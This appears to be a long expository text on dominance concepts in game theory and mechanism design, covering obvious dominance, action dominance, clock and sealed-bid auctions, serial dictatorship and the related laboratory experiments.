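The table has two Nash equilibria in which neither firm randomises. In one, the entrant enters and the incumbent accommodates. In the other, the entrant stays out because the incumbent would fight. The threat doesn't reduce the incumbent's payoff as long as the entrant believes it, but if the entrant did enter, the incumbent would lose 2 by fighting. Accommodating therefore gives the incumbent a higher expected payoff whenever the probability of entry is positive.

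Nash equilibrium allows this threat because it requires choices to be optimal only at information sets that play reaches. *Dominated Actions in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) states that, with perfect recall, a player in a Nash equilibrium never takes a strictly dominated action at an information set that play reaches with positive probability. When the entrant stays out, play never reaches the incumbent's set, so the result doesn't apply. The threat doesn't have to be certain. If the incumbent would fight with probability f, the entrant's expected payoff from entering is 1 − 2f, so staying out is optimal whenever f is at least one half.

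Accommodating is the incumbent's weakly dominant strategy, which rules out its threat to fight. If the incumbent accommodates, the entrant gets 1 by entering and 0 by staying out, so it enters. The entrant has no weakly dominant strategy, because entering is better than staying out if the incumbent accommodates and worse if it fights. It therefore has to predict what the incumbent will do.

Suppose instead that the incumbent must commit to its response in a sealed letter before it knows whether the entrant has entered, and the entrant doesn't see the letter. The payoff table is the same, so accommodating is still weakly dominant. But the incumbent's only information set now includes both the case where the entrant enters and the case where it stays out, and the incumbent has to notice that fighting can hurt only in the first. In the original tree, the incumbent acts only after entry, so it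 never has to consider the case where the entrant stays out.

If the entrant reads the letter before deciding, the game changes because the entrant can now choose the strategy "enter only if the letter says accommodate". Against that strategy, the incumbent earns 2 by fighting and 1 by accommodating. Against an entrant who enters regardless, it earns −1 by fighting and 1 by accommodating. The incumbent therefore no longer has a weakly dominant strategy. Its threat is also no longer empty, because the letter commits it to fight.

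### A tough incumbent

Now suppose the incumbent may be "tough", a private type that gets 1.5 from a fight instead of −1. The entrant's payoffs stay as they were. These are the incumbent's payoffs:

| | Entrant stays out | Entrant enters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary type fights | 2 | −1 |
| Ordinary type accommodates | 2 | 1 |
| Tough type fights | 2 | 1.5 |
| Tough type accommodates | 2 | 1 |

Accommodating is weakly dominant for the ordinary type, and fighting is weakly dominant for the tough type. In Harsanyi's version of the game, the incumbent has two information sets after entry, one for each type. Play reaches the tough type's set only if chance draws that type and the entrant enters. Dominance is therefore tested separately for each type, and the result does not depend on the probability of drawing a tough type.

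That probability does matter to the entrant. It can't tell the types apart, so both draws are in one information set. If the tough type has probability p and each type makes its dominant choice, the entrant's payoff from entering is −1 with probability p and 1 with probability 1 − p, so its expected payoff is 1 − 2p. The entrant should enter if p is below one half and stay out if p is above it. The expected payoff from entering is 0.4 at p = 0.3 and −0.4 at p = 0.7.

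The cutoff of one half also depends on the ordinary type always accommodating. Suppose the ordinary type fights by mistake one time in ten. The probability of a fight is then p + 0.1(1 − p), which is below one half only if p is below about 0.44. At p = 0.45, an entrant who ignored such mistakes would enter and lose a little on average.

Entering is strictly dominant for an entrant whose costs are so low that it would earn 0.5 even in a fight.

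### From strategies to single actions

The incumbent moves only once, so when it chooses an action after entry, it also chooses a strategy. The problem is harder for a player who moves again later, because the value of her current action depends on what she does afterwards. Catonini and Xue (2020) show in *Local dominance* that she can still check a strategy action by action.

Catonini and Xue compare two actions at an information set by matching their continuations, which are the player's choices at the information sets that follow each action. An action is weakly dominant at the set if, for every other action there and every continuation after that other action, the player has some continuation after the first action that gives her at least as high a payoff in every contingency that reaches the set. They prove that a strategy is weakly dominant exactly when it prescribes an action that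 is weakly dominant in this sense at every information set it reaches.

In the following game, a rival has secretly chosen l or r. The player chooses Up or Down and then moves once more, still without knowing the rival's choice:

| Player's plan | Rival chose l | Rival chose r |
|---|---|---|
| Up, then x | 10 | 3 |
| Up, then y | 4 | 6 |
| Down, then v | 8 | 2 |
| Down, then w | 3 | 5 |

Up is weakly dominant at the opening. If she was going to play v after Down, she can play x after Up and get 10 instead of 8 against l, or 3 instead of 2 against r. If she was going to play w, she can play y after Up and get 4 instead of 3 against l, or 6 instead of 5 against r. The definition allows her choice after Up to depend on which plan after Down it replaces. But she has no weakly dominant strategy, because after Up, x is better against l and y is better against r. The theorem therefore requires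 a weakly dominant action at every information set the strategy reaches.

One half of the theorem follows from the test at reached sets. If a is weakly dominant, its continuation is a match for every continuation after any other action. For the other half, suppose every action that a prescribes at the sets it reaches is weakly dominant, and let b depart from a at some set. We can replace b's action there with a's and b's continuation with the match for it, without lowering the payoff in any contingency that reaches the set. The new strategy agrees with a for at least one more move. If it departs from a at later sets, we repeat the replacement at each of them. The game is finite, so the replacements end at a strategy that behaves like a, and a's payoff is therefore at least as high as b's.

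A player can compare even more loosely by choosing the best continuation separately for each contingency, as if she would later know what the rival had done. Catonini and Xue call this wishful thinking. Suppose that Down now ends the game and pays 8 against l and 5 against r, while Up leads to x or y as before. Neither x nor y matches Down against both l and r, because x pays only 3 against r and y pays only 4 against l. A wishful player compares x's 10 with Down's 8 against l, and y's 6 with Down's 5 against r, and concludes that Up is better.

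Her conclusion is wrong for that set alone, since Down guarantees 5 and neither continuation after Up does. But a strategy that passes the wishful comparison at every set it reaches is weakly dominant. At the last sets she has no later moves to be wishful about, so the prescribed action must be best in every contingency. Working backwards, the strategy itself then yields all the payoffs she hoped for at earlier sets. In the example, no strategy that begins with Up passes at every set, because neither x nor y is best in both contingencies.

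Catonini and Xue conclude in a 2021 revision that if a designer splits a direct mechanism into several steps and it stays strategy-proof, a player can find her weakly dominant strategy without planning the whole game in advance.

### Checking one change at a time

A simpler check considers only one-shot deviations, which change one action and hold the rest of the plan fixed. This check can miss a better plan if it covers only the information sets that the original plan reaches. Suppose a player can stop and get 5, or go on and then choose between 10 and 0. Her plan is to stop, and to choose 0 if she had gone on. The plan reaches only the first information set, where the only one-shot deviation is to go on. That leads to 0, which is worse than 5, so the check finds no improvement. But the plan isn't weakly dominant, because going on and choosing 10 gives her 10 instead of 5.

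The plan contains two mistakes, and correcting either one alone doesn't improve her payoff. If she changes only her later choice from 0 to 10, she still stops first and gets 5, and if she changes only her decision to stop, she gets 0. The test at reached sets detects the problem because it compares the plan with every strategy that departs from it at the first move, including the one that corrects both mistakes. Matching continuations also detects it, since stopping gives 5 and can't match the continuation that gives 10.

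Game theorists use the standard one-shot deviation principle to check whether a strategy is optimal against given opponents. It tests the strategy's choice at each information set as if play had reached that point, even if the strategy's own earlier moves rule this out. A strategy that chooses 0 when 10 is available therefore fails.

We can also check dominance using one-shot deviations. A strategy is weakly dominant if no one-shot deviation does better at any information set, reached or not, in any contingency that reaches it. Suppose we fix a contingency and compare our strategy with an alternative. At the last point on the alternative's path where it departs from ours, switching to our strategy from then on gives at least as high a payoff. Repeating this for each earlier departure, from last to first, shows that our strategy does at least as well as the alternative.

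But checking every information set is too demanding. AH is weakly dominant in the modified tree but fails this check because it chooses H over G at a set it never reaches. A one-shot principle for dominance has to ignore harmless mistakes like this one and still detect the harmful pair of mistakes in "stop, and choose 0".

### Actions that are best whatever the player does later

Zhang checks only the information sets that the recommended strategy reaches, but varies the rest of the player's plan. A strategy is action dominant if, at every information set it reaches, its action gives the player at least as high a payoff as any other action there, in every contingency that reaches the set and for every plan she might have for her other sets. Each comparison holds that plan fixed and changes only the action at that one set. A mechanism is action-proof if every type of every player has an action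 dominant strategy.

We can treat the player as a team with a separate member for each information set, an idea Zhang traces to Reinhard Selten's 1975 work. An action is then weakly dominant for a team member if it is best whatever her opponents and teammates do.

Action dominance is stronger than weak dominance. It requires every continuation after the recommended action to do at least as well as every continuation after the alternative, while Catonini and Xue's condition requires only some good continuation after the recommended action. In the stopping game, "go on, then choose 10" is weakly dominant but not action dominant, because going on and then choosing 0 is worse than stopping.

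The difference appears in English auctions with alternating bids, where two bidders take turns either raising the price or leaving. Suppose the object is worth 10 to a bidder and she could bid 2 at her first turn. Any weakly dominant strategy must have her bid, since her rival may leave at once and let her win for 2. But if she would later bid too high and win at 12, she would lose 2 by bidding now and nothing by leaving. Bidding is right only if she can rely on herself to stop in time, so the auction is not action-proof.

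A mechanism in which each player moves only once is action-proof whenever it is strategy-proof, because the player has no other choices to vary. The sealed-bid second-price auction is one example. Another is a procedure in which people take turns picking one of the remaining objects. The second of three people may face any of three pairs of objects, depending on what the first person took. She needs a plan for each pair, but she never faces more than one pair in a single play of the game, so a bad plan for one can't affect the outcome of a good choice from another.

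Zhang calls a strategy strictly action dominant if, in addition, each of these comparisons is strict in at least one contingency. If a type has such a strategy, she can find a weakly dominant strategy by one-shot deviations alone. She starts from any plan and changes one action whenever the new plan weakly dominates the old one, until no such change is left. Each new plan weakly dominates all earlier ones, so she never repeats a plan and must stop in a finite game.

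Suppose her final plan still differed from the strictly action dominant strategy at an information set that both reach. Whatever the rest of her plan, switching to the dominant strategy's action there would do at least as well in every contingency and strictly better in at least one, so she would not have stopped making changes. Her final plan therefore agrees with the strictly action dominant strategy at every information set that both reach, and the two are payoff-equivalent.

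Zhang also proves the converse for types where any two weakly dominant strategies choose the same action at every information set they both reach. If the search always ends at a weakly dominant strategy for such a type, the type has a strictly action dominant strategy. The theorem is therefore a one-shot deviation principle for dominance.

The condition rules out games with duplicates. Suppose a player chooses between two doors, and behind each she can choose 10 or 0. Every search ends at a plan that gives her 10, because she can always switch to 10 behind the door she has picked. But neither door is action dominant. The left door is worse if she would choose 0 behind it and 10 behind the right one, and the right door is worse if she would do the reverse.

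Strictness matters too. Suppose a player fills in a two-digit puzzle one digit at a time and gets 1 if both digits are right and 0 otherwise. The right first digit is action dominant, since no later plan makes a wrong one better. But suppose she plans to enter a wrong first digit, and would also enter a wrong second digit after a right first one. Correcting either mistake alone still leaves her with 0, so a search that changes one action at a time finds no improvement. Zhang makes this argument about Sudoku, where a player filling in one cell at a time can get stuck in the same way.

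In an action-proof mechanism, a player doesn't need to plan her own later moves, but she must still compare her actions in each contingency. Li's obvious dominance removes the second task instead of the first, because it compares the worst case of one strategy with the best case of another.

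## Why can a weakly dominant strategy be hard to recognise?

Two games with the same normal form have the same weakly dominant strategies, but players can find them more often in one game than in the other. The best-known example is the second-price auction and its open counterpart, the ascending clock auction. In a clock auction, the price starts low and rises in small steps, and at each step every remaining bidder decides whether to stay in or leave for good. When only one bidder remains, she wins and pays the current price.

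Suppose the bidders in a clock auction see only the price. Planning to leave at a price of 10 then has the same result as a sealed second-price bid of 10. The bidder wins if all her rivals leave earlier, and she pays the price at which the last of them left. Leaving at one's value is therefore weakly dominant, just as bidding one's value is. Yet John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin reported in 1987 that laboratory subjects followed the dominant strategy much more often in the clock auction than in the sealed-bid auction, where subjects tended to bid too much. Li proposed a way to distinguish the two auctions.

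### Worst case against best case

A strategy a is obviously dominant if, at each earliest point of departure from every alternative b, the worst payoff that a can still give is at least as high as the best payoff that b can still give. An earliest point of departure is an information set that both strategies reach and where they first choose differently. In symbols, the condition is min u(a, c) ≥ max u(b, c′), where c and c′ each range over all contingencies that reach the information set.

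The test is harder to pass than weak dominance because the two contingencies c and c′ may differ. Any strategy that passes is also weakly dominant, because in any single contingency a gives at least its worst payoff and b gives at most its best.

Whether a weakly dominant strategy is also obviously dominant can depend on the form of the game. Take the incumbent firm facing a possible entrant. In the game tree, the incumbent chooses after entry, when accommodating gives 1 and fighting gives −1, so accommodating is obviously dominant. If the incumbent instead commits itself in a sealed letter that the entrant doesn't see, accommodating is still weakly dominant but no longer obviously dominant, because its worst result is 1 and the best result of fighting is 2, which the incumbent gets if the entrant stays out.

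The clock auction and the sealed-bid auction differ in the same way. Take a bidder who values the object at 10:

| Where she chooses | Worst result of the dominant strategy | Best result of departing from it |
|---|---|---|
| Clock at 6 | 0, if she stays and later leaves at 10 | 0, if she leaves now |
| Clock at 10 | 0, if she leaves | 0, if she stays and wins for 10 or later leaves |
| Sealed bid, 10 against 12 | 0, if she loses | 10, if she wins and pays nothing |

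In the clock auction, the dominant strategy passes the test at every price. The sealed bid of 10 fails, because a bid of 12 would win the object for nothing if every rival bid 0. A bid of 10 would also win it for nothing in that case, but the test compares the worst outcome of bidding 10 with the best outcome of bidding 12, even though the two occur against different rival bids. No other sealed bid can pass either, because an obviously dominant strategy must be weakly dominant and only the bid of 10 is.

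Serial dictatorship, in which people choose from a set of objects in order of priority, also has an obvious and a less obvious form. If each person picks an object when her turn comes, taking her favourite of those left is obviously dominant, since she receives whatever she takes. Alternatively, everyone submits a ranking at the start and a computer makes the picks. An honest ranking is then weakly dominant but not obviously dominant, because with it she may get her third choice if others take the top two, while with a list that swaps her top two she may get her second choice.

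Obvious dominance treats chance moves like other players' moves and doesn't average over them. Accepting the fair coin toss that pays 3 or −1 is weakly dominant in Li's sense, but it isn't obviously dominant, because its worst result is −1 and refusing always gives 0.

### What a player can see without reasoning case by case

To find a weakly dominant strategy, a player usually has to consider each thing a rival might do and check that the same strategy is at least as good as any other in every case. Li models a player who can't reason this way. This player knows which outcomes each of her plans might lead to, but can't compare what two plans would lead to in the same case.

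Two games look the same to a player. In both, she chooses L or R without seeing whether her rival has chosen l or r.

| | First game, rival plays l | First game, rival plays r | Second game, rival plays l | Second game, rival plays r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| R | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

A player who knows only the possible results of each of her moves may be unable to tell that one of them is dominant. Suppose that in each of two games, L can give her 4 or 2 and R can give her 3 or 1. In the first game, L gives her 4 when R would give 3, and 2 when R would give 1, so L is strictly dominant. In the second game, L gives her 2 and R gives her 3 if her opponent plays r, so L is not dominant. She can't tell which game she is in, so she can't tell that L is dominant in the first one.

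Li calls two games indistinguishable for a player if we can match her information sets and actions in one game with those in the other so that the same sequences of them can occur in both games and the same outcomes can follow each sequence. Li proves that a strategy is obviously dominant in a game if and only if its counterpart is weakly dominant in every game that the player can't distinguish from it.

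For one direction, suppose a is not obviously dominant. Then at some earliest point of departure, the best result of some alternative b is higher than the worst result of a. We can build a new game in which the other players follow a fixed script that leads to this information set. If the player then takes the action that a prescribes, the script leads to a's worst result, and if she takes b's action, it leads to b's best result. The new game also contains a copy of the original game, which a chance move she doesn't see selects with probability zero. All her original experiences and outcomes therefore remain possible, so she can't distinguish the new game from the old one. But b does better than a in the new game, so a is not weakly dominant there.

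For the other direction, suppose a is not weakly dominant in some indistinguishable game. Then another strategy b gives her a better result than a in some contingency, and the two strategies first choose different actions at one of her information sets. Both results are also possible after the matching information set in the original game. The best result of b after that set is therefore higher than the worst result of a, so a is not obviously dominant.

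The theorem may explain why people overbid in a second-price auction. A bidder might confuse it with a third-price auction, in which the winner pays the third-highest bid, because in both auctions she either wins at a price no higher than her bid or wins nothing. If she values the object at 10 and her rivals bid 11 and 4, a bid of 12 wins the third-price auction at a price of 4, and a bid of 10 loses. A bidder who isn't sure which auction she is in therefore can't rule out that she would do better by bidding above her value.

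In many theories of mistakes in games, players understand the rules and are wrong only about one another. For example, they may underestimate how carefully others think. Wrong beliefs about other players can't explain overbidding, because a weakly dominant strategy is a best reply to every belief about them. Li traces overbidding to a partial understanding of the rules.

Distrust, like confusion, can lead a bidder away from her dominant strategy. Bidders in a second-price sealed-bid auction don't see their rivals' bids, so a dishonest auctioneer could raise the price by inventing a bid just below the winner's. In a clock auction the auctioneer could invent rivals too, but a bidder would still do best by staying until the price reached her value. Li proves that a designer can implement a rule for choosing outcomes in obviously dominant strategies exactly when she could implement it by making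 each participant only promises that the participant could catch her breaking.

Some rules have no version in which honesty is obviously dominant. Li's example is top trading cycles, a procedure for people who each own one object. Everyone points to the owner of the object they like best, people who form a cycle trade and leave, and the others repeat the process. Reporting one's true preferences is weakly dominant. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carl each prefer either of the other two objects to their own, and Ann is the first to have a real choice. She likes Bob's object best. If she asks for it, Bob and Carl may want each other's objects and trade, which leaves her with her own. If she asks for Carl's object, Carl may want hers, and she gets an object she prefers to her own. The worst outcome from honesty is therefore worse for her than the best outcome from lying, so honesty is not obviously dominant.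 The same argument applies if Bob or Carl goes first, so no game tree makes honesty obviously dominant for all three.

### Relying on one's own later choices

At a price of 6, staying in the clock auction is safe for a bidder with value 10 only if she later leaves before the price passes 10. Obvious dominance assumes that she will, because it holds the rest of the recommended strategy fixed. Pycia and Troyan (2023) drop this assumption in *A Theory of Simplicity in Games and Mechanism Design*. They call a strategy strongly obviously dominant if, at every information set it reaches, the worst result that can follow its action is at least as good as the best result that can follow any other action, allowing for anything that the player and everyone else might do later.

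The clock auction generally fails this stricter test. If our bidder stays at 6, she might later forget to stop and win at 13, which is worse than leaving now. If she leaves, she gives up the chance to win at 6. So the worst result of each action is worse than the best result of the other.

An offer to sell an object at a fixed price is strongly obviously strategy-proof, since the buyer makes one choice and knows the result of each option. So is serial dictatorship in which people choose in turn. Pycia and Troyan show that designers can reproduce the outcomes of any strongly obviously strategy-proof mechanism by letting each person move at most once and choose from a menu. Requiring this property limits what a designer can achieve. If bidders can have three or more different values, a sequence of fixed-price offers can't always sell the object to the bidder who values it most, but a clock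 auction can.

Between these two extremes, players may plan a limited number of moves ahead. In the clock auction, planning one move ahead is enough. At a price of 6, the bidder can plan to stay now and leave at her next opportunity, which guarantees her at least 0. She can then make the same plan again if the price is still below her value.

An obviously dominant strategy can still be hard to recognise. If White has a winning strategy in chess, that strategy is obviously dominant, because its worst result at every position it reaches is a win. Yet people find chess difficult. Strong obvious dominance excludes the winning strategy, because White may blunder after a winning move.

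Zhang arranges the four notions of dominance by two questions: how the player compares contingencies, and whether she relies on her own later moves.

| | Relies on her later moves | Doesn't rely on them |
|---|---|---|
| Compares payoffs in each contingency | Weak dominance | Action dominance |
| Compares worst case with best case | Obvious dominance | Strong obvious dominance |

Obvious dominance and action dominance make a dominant strategy easier to recognise in different ways, and neither implies the other. The dominant bid in a sealed-bid second-price auction is action dominant but not obviously dominant. If a player can stop and get 5, or go on and choose between 10 and 0, the strategy "go on, then choose 10" is obviously dominant but not action dominant.

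### Dividing the contingencies into groups

A player may be able to tell some contingencies apart without considering every one. In the following example, a rival has four possible moves:

| | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Move 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy a | 9 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Strategy b | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 |

Strategy a is better than b against every move, but it is not obviously dominant because its worst payoff is 3 and the best payoff of b is 7. If the player separates moves 1 and 2 from moves 3 and 4, she needs only two comparisons to see that a is better. In one group the worst payoff of a is 8 and the best payoff of b is 7. In the other group, the worst payoff of a is 3 and the best payoff of b is 2.

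Luyao Zhang and Dan Levin defined a notion of this kind, with groups of contingencies. Arribillaga, Massó and Neme (2024), in *Obvious Strategy-proofness with Respect to a Partition*, group the players instead. For each combination of strategies that the others in her group might play, a player compares the worst case with the best case over what outsiders may do. The idea is that people in the same group may have talked beforehand and formed a shared view of what each of them will do. The notion is the same as ordinary strategy-proofness if all players are in one group, and the same as obvious strategy-proofness if every player is alone.

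Grouping doesn't always help. Suppose our bidder with value 10 has Bob in her group and Carl outside it. If Bob bids 3, her bid of 10 might still lose to Carl and give her 0, while a bid of 12 might win at 3 and give her 7. So the sealed bid of 10 fails this test too.

### Li's experiment

Li tested the theory in 2015 with 144 subjects at Ohio State University, who played in groups of four. He compared three pairs of mechanisms. Both mechanisms in a pair should lead to the same outcome if everyone plays a dominant strategy, but that strategy is obviously dominant in only one.

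One pair consisted of a sealed-bid second-price auction and a clock auction for a money prize. Each subject's value was the sum of a group-wide amount between $10 and $110 and a private amount between $0 and $20. Subjects knew only their own total. The winner earned her value minus the price.

Another pair of auctions added a random amount X, between $0 and $3, which subjects learned only after the auction. In the sealed-bid version, the highest bidder won only if her bid exceeded the second-highest by more than X, and she paid the second-highest bid plus X. In the clock version, the price rose by a further X after only one bidder remained, and she won if she stayed in until the end. It was still dominant to bid one's value in the first version and to leave when the price reached one's value in the second. Li added these auctions because subjects might have seen ordinary auctions outside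 the laboratory but had probably not seen these.

The remaining pair used serial dictatorship to allocate four prizes worth between $0 and $1.25. Everyone saw the prizes. Subjects either submitted rankings, knowing their own priority score but not the others', or took turns picking.

Li measured mistakes in the auctions by the average gap between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value, which would be zero if everyone played a dominant strategy. For serial dictatorship, Li used the share of games that did not end in the dominant-strategy outcome.

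| | Rounds | Sealed bids or lists | Clock or turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary auction | 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| Ordinary auction | 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| Auction with X | 1–5 | $3.99 | $1.83 |
| Auction with X | 6–10 | $3.69 | $1.29 |
| Serial dictatorship | 1–5 | 43.3% | 7.8% |
| Serial dictatorship | 6–10 | 28.9% | 6.7% |

All the differences between the two columns are statistically significant and large compared with the stakes. With dominant play, the winner of an ordinary auction could expect a profit of about $4, which is less than the average sealed-bid error in either half of the experiment.

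Over ten rounds, 36% of the serial dictatorships with lists did not end in the dominant-strategy outcome, compared with 7% of those with turns. The most common mistake was to swap the two best prizes on the list. Someone who does this may be trying to improve her odds by asking for a less popular prize, but under these rules that can't help.

Serial dictatorship is useful for checking whether social motives explain subjects' mistakes, because the prizes have a fixed total value and one subject's choice can't change the group's total payoff. Spite towards the winner might explain some overbidding in an auction, but it would be hard to explain the mistakes in both settings by the same social motive.

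In 2017 Li ran serial dictatorship once per group with prizes up to twelve times as large. With 404 new subjects, 40% of games missed the dominant-strategy outcome when subjects submitted lists, compared with 8% when they took turns. Subjects who submitted a wrong list lost $2.30 on average. The gap was about as wide as before, despite the higher stakes and single round.

Li lists two kinds of difficulty that obvious dominance doesn't measure. Giving the right answers is an obviously dominant strategy in any multiple-choice maths quiz, however hard the questions are. Players may also struggle to find the right strategy in a deep game tree, even if they could easily verify it once someone pointed it out.

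### Taking the clock auction apart

In Li's clock auction, unlike in the sealed-bid auction, subjects watched a price rise, decided during the rise when to leave, and saw how many rivals remained. Of these differences, only deciding during the rise makes the dominant strategy obvious.

Zhang discusses a 2022 experiment in which Yves Breitmoser and Sebastian Schweighofer-Kodritsch repeated Li's auctions and added intermediate versions. In one version, subjects submitted sealed bids and then watched a clock reveal the result, exiting automatically when the clock reached their bid. This "passive clock" was strategically a sealed-bid auction because subjects could not act after submitting their bids. In another version, subjects bid on a live clock that didn't show when rivals left.

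The table breaks down the total reduction in deviations from truthful bidding, from the sealed-bid auction to Li's clock auction:

| Change to the auction | Does it make the dominant strategy obvious? | Share of the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Show a clock after sealed bids | No | About half |
| Let subjects bid on the clock | Yes | 12%, not significant |
| Show when rivals leave | It already was | Almost 40% |

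The step that Li's theory relies on had no significant effect in this comparison, and nearly all of the improvement came from two steps that are irrelevant to the theory. Seeing rivals leave has no strategic value when values are private, and it helped subjects significantly only when they saw it while bidding.

Someone who takes part in an auction only once may still gain more from a live clock than from a passive one. The passive clock's benefit appeared about one round later than the live clock's, as one would expect, since subjects submitted their first bid before they had seen a clock. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch conclude that subjects discover the dominant strategy by learning from feedback.

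They also estimated statistical models of how subjects chose their bids. In every version with a clock, including the passive ones, the best-fitting model was one in which the subject decides at each price whether to go on or stop. A model in which the subject weighs all possible bids at once fit best only in the plain sealed-bid auction.

Evidence from other mechanisms is mixed. Inácio Bó and Rustamdjan Hakimov compared three versions of serial dictatorship, in which players submit lists, take turns picking, or all make tentative picks and pick again if someone with higher priority takes their object. Picking truthfully is not obviously dominant with tentative picks, because the player may lose the object. Zhang reports that subjects played truthfully 72% of the time with lists, 75% with tentative picks and 98% with turns. The rise from 75% to 98% supports Li, because taking turns makes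 the dominant strategy obvious. But subjects received no better objects with turns than with tentative picks, so many of the mistakes under tentative picks probably made no difference to the result.

In another experiment, Alexander Brown, Daniel Stephenson and Rodrigo Velez tested an obviously strategy-proof procedure for dividing a fixed amount among people who each have an ideal share. Subjects took more actions consistent with their dominant strategy than in a procedure where they only reported their ideal share, but the groups did not reach the intended outcome more often. The experimenters attribute this to mistakes that accumulated over the several moves the obviously strategy-proof procedure required.

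### Comparing neighbouring strategies

Zhang argues that players can also recognise a dominant strategy by comparing similar strategies. In Zhang's example, one bidder in a sealed-bid second-price auction values the object at $3.50. Bids are whole dollars up to $7, and nobody wins if the highest bids tie. The dominant bid is 4. To compare it directly with 7, she has to consider three cases, in which the highest rival bid is 4, 5 or 6. But bids of 4 and 5 give different results only if the highest rival bid is 4, when a bid of 5 wins at a price of 4 and loses her 50 cents. Bids of 3 and 4 give different results only if the highest rival bid is 3, when a bid of 4 earns her 50 cents.

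Raising her bid from any b to b + 1 changes her payoff only if the highest rival bid is b, and then by her value minus b. The raise helps when b is below her value and hurts when b is above it. If she starts at any bid and keeps moving to a neighbouring bid that weakly dominates her current one, she ends at a dominant bid.

Zhang calls a mechanism local improvement solvable if this kind of search always ends at a weakly dominant strategy, for every type and from every starting point. Whether a mechanism has this property depends on which strategies count as neighbours. The search through one-shot deviations in action-proof mechanisms treats strategies as neighbours if they differ at a single information set. If every strategy is a neighbour of every other, the property is the same as strategy-proofness.

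When people submit rankings, the natural neighbours of a list are the lists that swap two adjacent entries. Take a mechanism without randomisation in which submitting the true ranking is dominant, whatever that ranking is. Suppose one list has object o just above object o′, a second list reverses them, and the two lists bring a person different objects, x and y respectively. Because honesty is dominant, she must prefer x to y if the first list is her true ranking, and y to x if the second is. The two lists disagree only about o and o′, so x must be o and y must be o′. Swapping two adjacent entries can therefore change what she receives only by exchanging one of those objects for the other.

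A person who understood this would never swap her two favourites, which was the most common mistake in Li's experiment. She could get from any list to her true ranking by correcting one adjacent pair at a time, if each pair could affect what she gets in at least one contingency.

In a sealed-bid auction, a bidder just writes down a number, and nothing in the rules prompts her to compare it with neighbouring bids. On a clock, she chooses at every price between leaving now and staying for one more step, which amounts to comparing bids of b and b + 1. Watching a passive clock may also lead her to think through her bid one price at a time. Zhang therefore expects passive clocks to help, although obvious dominance alone gives no reason to expect this.

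However, showing subjects their own bids on a clock also gives them feedback. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether they learned from the comparison or just from seeing more of what happened, and the one-round delay is consistent with both explanations.

A simple explanation of the rules seems to be less effective. Yannai Gonczarowski, Ori Heffetz and Clayton Thomas told some bidders that their rivals' bids set a price, and that their own bid only determined whether they bought at that price. This description is close to a proof that bidding one's value is dominant. Truthful bidding was no more common among these bidders than among those given the usual description. Zhang thinks the new description still didn't lead bidders to compare one bid with the next, though a null result could have other causes.

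### Where the two accounts disagree

In Zhang's pick-a-number game, two players each choose a whole number from 0 to K. Each gets her own number plus λ times the other's number, where λ is greater than K. Let K be 5 and λ be 10. Whatever the other player chooses, a player who raises her number by 1 raises her payoff by 1, so she can go directly to 5 by searching through neighbouring numbers.

Yet choosing 5 isn't obviously dominant. Its worst payoff is 5, if the other player chooses 0, while choosing 0 could yield as much as 50, if the other player chooses 5. The game looks hard in Li's sense because the other player's number greatly affects the payoff, even though it doesn't matter for the decision.

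Turning the game into a sequence of moves doesn't always solve the problem. When λ is 1, the players can take turns raising their numbers by one, and continuing to raise is obviously dominant because the amount already committed limits what a player can lose. But Zhang proves that when λ is greater than K, no strategy-proof game with the same outcomes makes the dominant strategy obvious. If a player could respond to information about the other's number, she could punish the other for choosing K, and choosing K would no longer be dominant.

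Chess shows the opposite disagreement. If White has a winning strategy, it is obviously dominant, but improving a plan one move at a time may not find it. Suppose White's plan contains a losing move that still wins if Black then makes a mistake, and another losing move at a later position that White reaches only after correcting the first. Correcting only the later move changes nothing because play never reaches it, and correcting only the earlier one can turn a win that relied on Black's mistake into a loss or a draw. White would have to correct both at once, so changing one move at a time leaves White stuck with a bad plan.

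Strong obvious dominance correctly classifies chess as hard, but it fails to classify Sudoku as hard. A Sudoku player has no opponent and faces no chance moves, so each filling of the grid has only one possible result. The correct filling is therefore dominant even in the strongest sense in the table above. Zhang's criterion does classify Sudoku as hard, because a search that corrects one digit at a time can get stuck, as in the two-digit puzzle.

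Obvious dominance explains why people struggle with sealed bids and lists, where they have to reason about cases that the game doesn't separate for them. Comparing neighbouring strategies may explain why the passive clock helped without changing the game. Neither account explains why seeing rivals leave helps so much, an effect Zhang attributes to learning. Zhang's criterion also doesn't predict that sealed bidders will overbid rather than underbid, or specify which strategies people treat as neighbours.

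As of October 2026, Zhang had proposed but not yet run an experiment on auctions of several identical items to bidders who each want at least two. One group would state how many items they want at each price as the price rises. A second group would have a separate account for each item and answer yes or no about one account at a time, which isolates the comparison between neighbouring strategies. A third group would submit sealed bids. Bidding truthfully is weakly dominant in all three versions and obviously dominant in none, and no bidder would see rivals reduce their demands. Zhang predicts the most truthful bidding with separate accounts and the least with sealed bids.

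## When do weakly dominant strategies lead to a single outcome?

Even if every type of every player has a weakly dominant strategy, and every player recognises it, more than one outcome may still be possible. A player can have several weakly dominant strategies, and her choice among them can affect the other players' payoffs but not her own. Players may also reach a Nash equilibrium in which some of them use strategies that are not weakly dominant.

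### Several weakly dominant strategies

Zhang notes that any two weakly dominant strategies of the same type are payoff-equivalent. If a and b are both weakly dominant, then u(a, c) ≥ u(b, c) and u(b, c) ≥ u(a, c) in every contingency c, so their payoffs are always equal. A weakly dominant strategy is therefore unique exactly when it weakly dominates every alternative, meaning that it also does strictly better than each one in some contingency.

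If we average over chance moves, as Li does, the same proof shows only that expected payoffs are equal. For example, a player who can take 1 for certain or toss a coin for 2 or 0 has two weakly dominant strategies in this sense, but they can give her different realized payoffs.

Payoff equivalence concerns only the player who owns the strategies. In Zhang's second-price auction with whole-dollar bids and no sale on a tie, bids of 10 and 11 are both weakly dominant for a bidder with value 10. With a single rival, they compare as follows:

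| Rival's bid | She bids 10 | She bids 11 | Her payoff either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | She wins and pays 9 | She wins and pays 9 | 1 |
| 10 | No sale | She wins and pays 10 | 0 |
| 11 | Rival wins and pays 10 | No sale | 0 |
| 12 | Rival wins and pays 10 | Rival wins and pays 11 | 0 |

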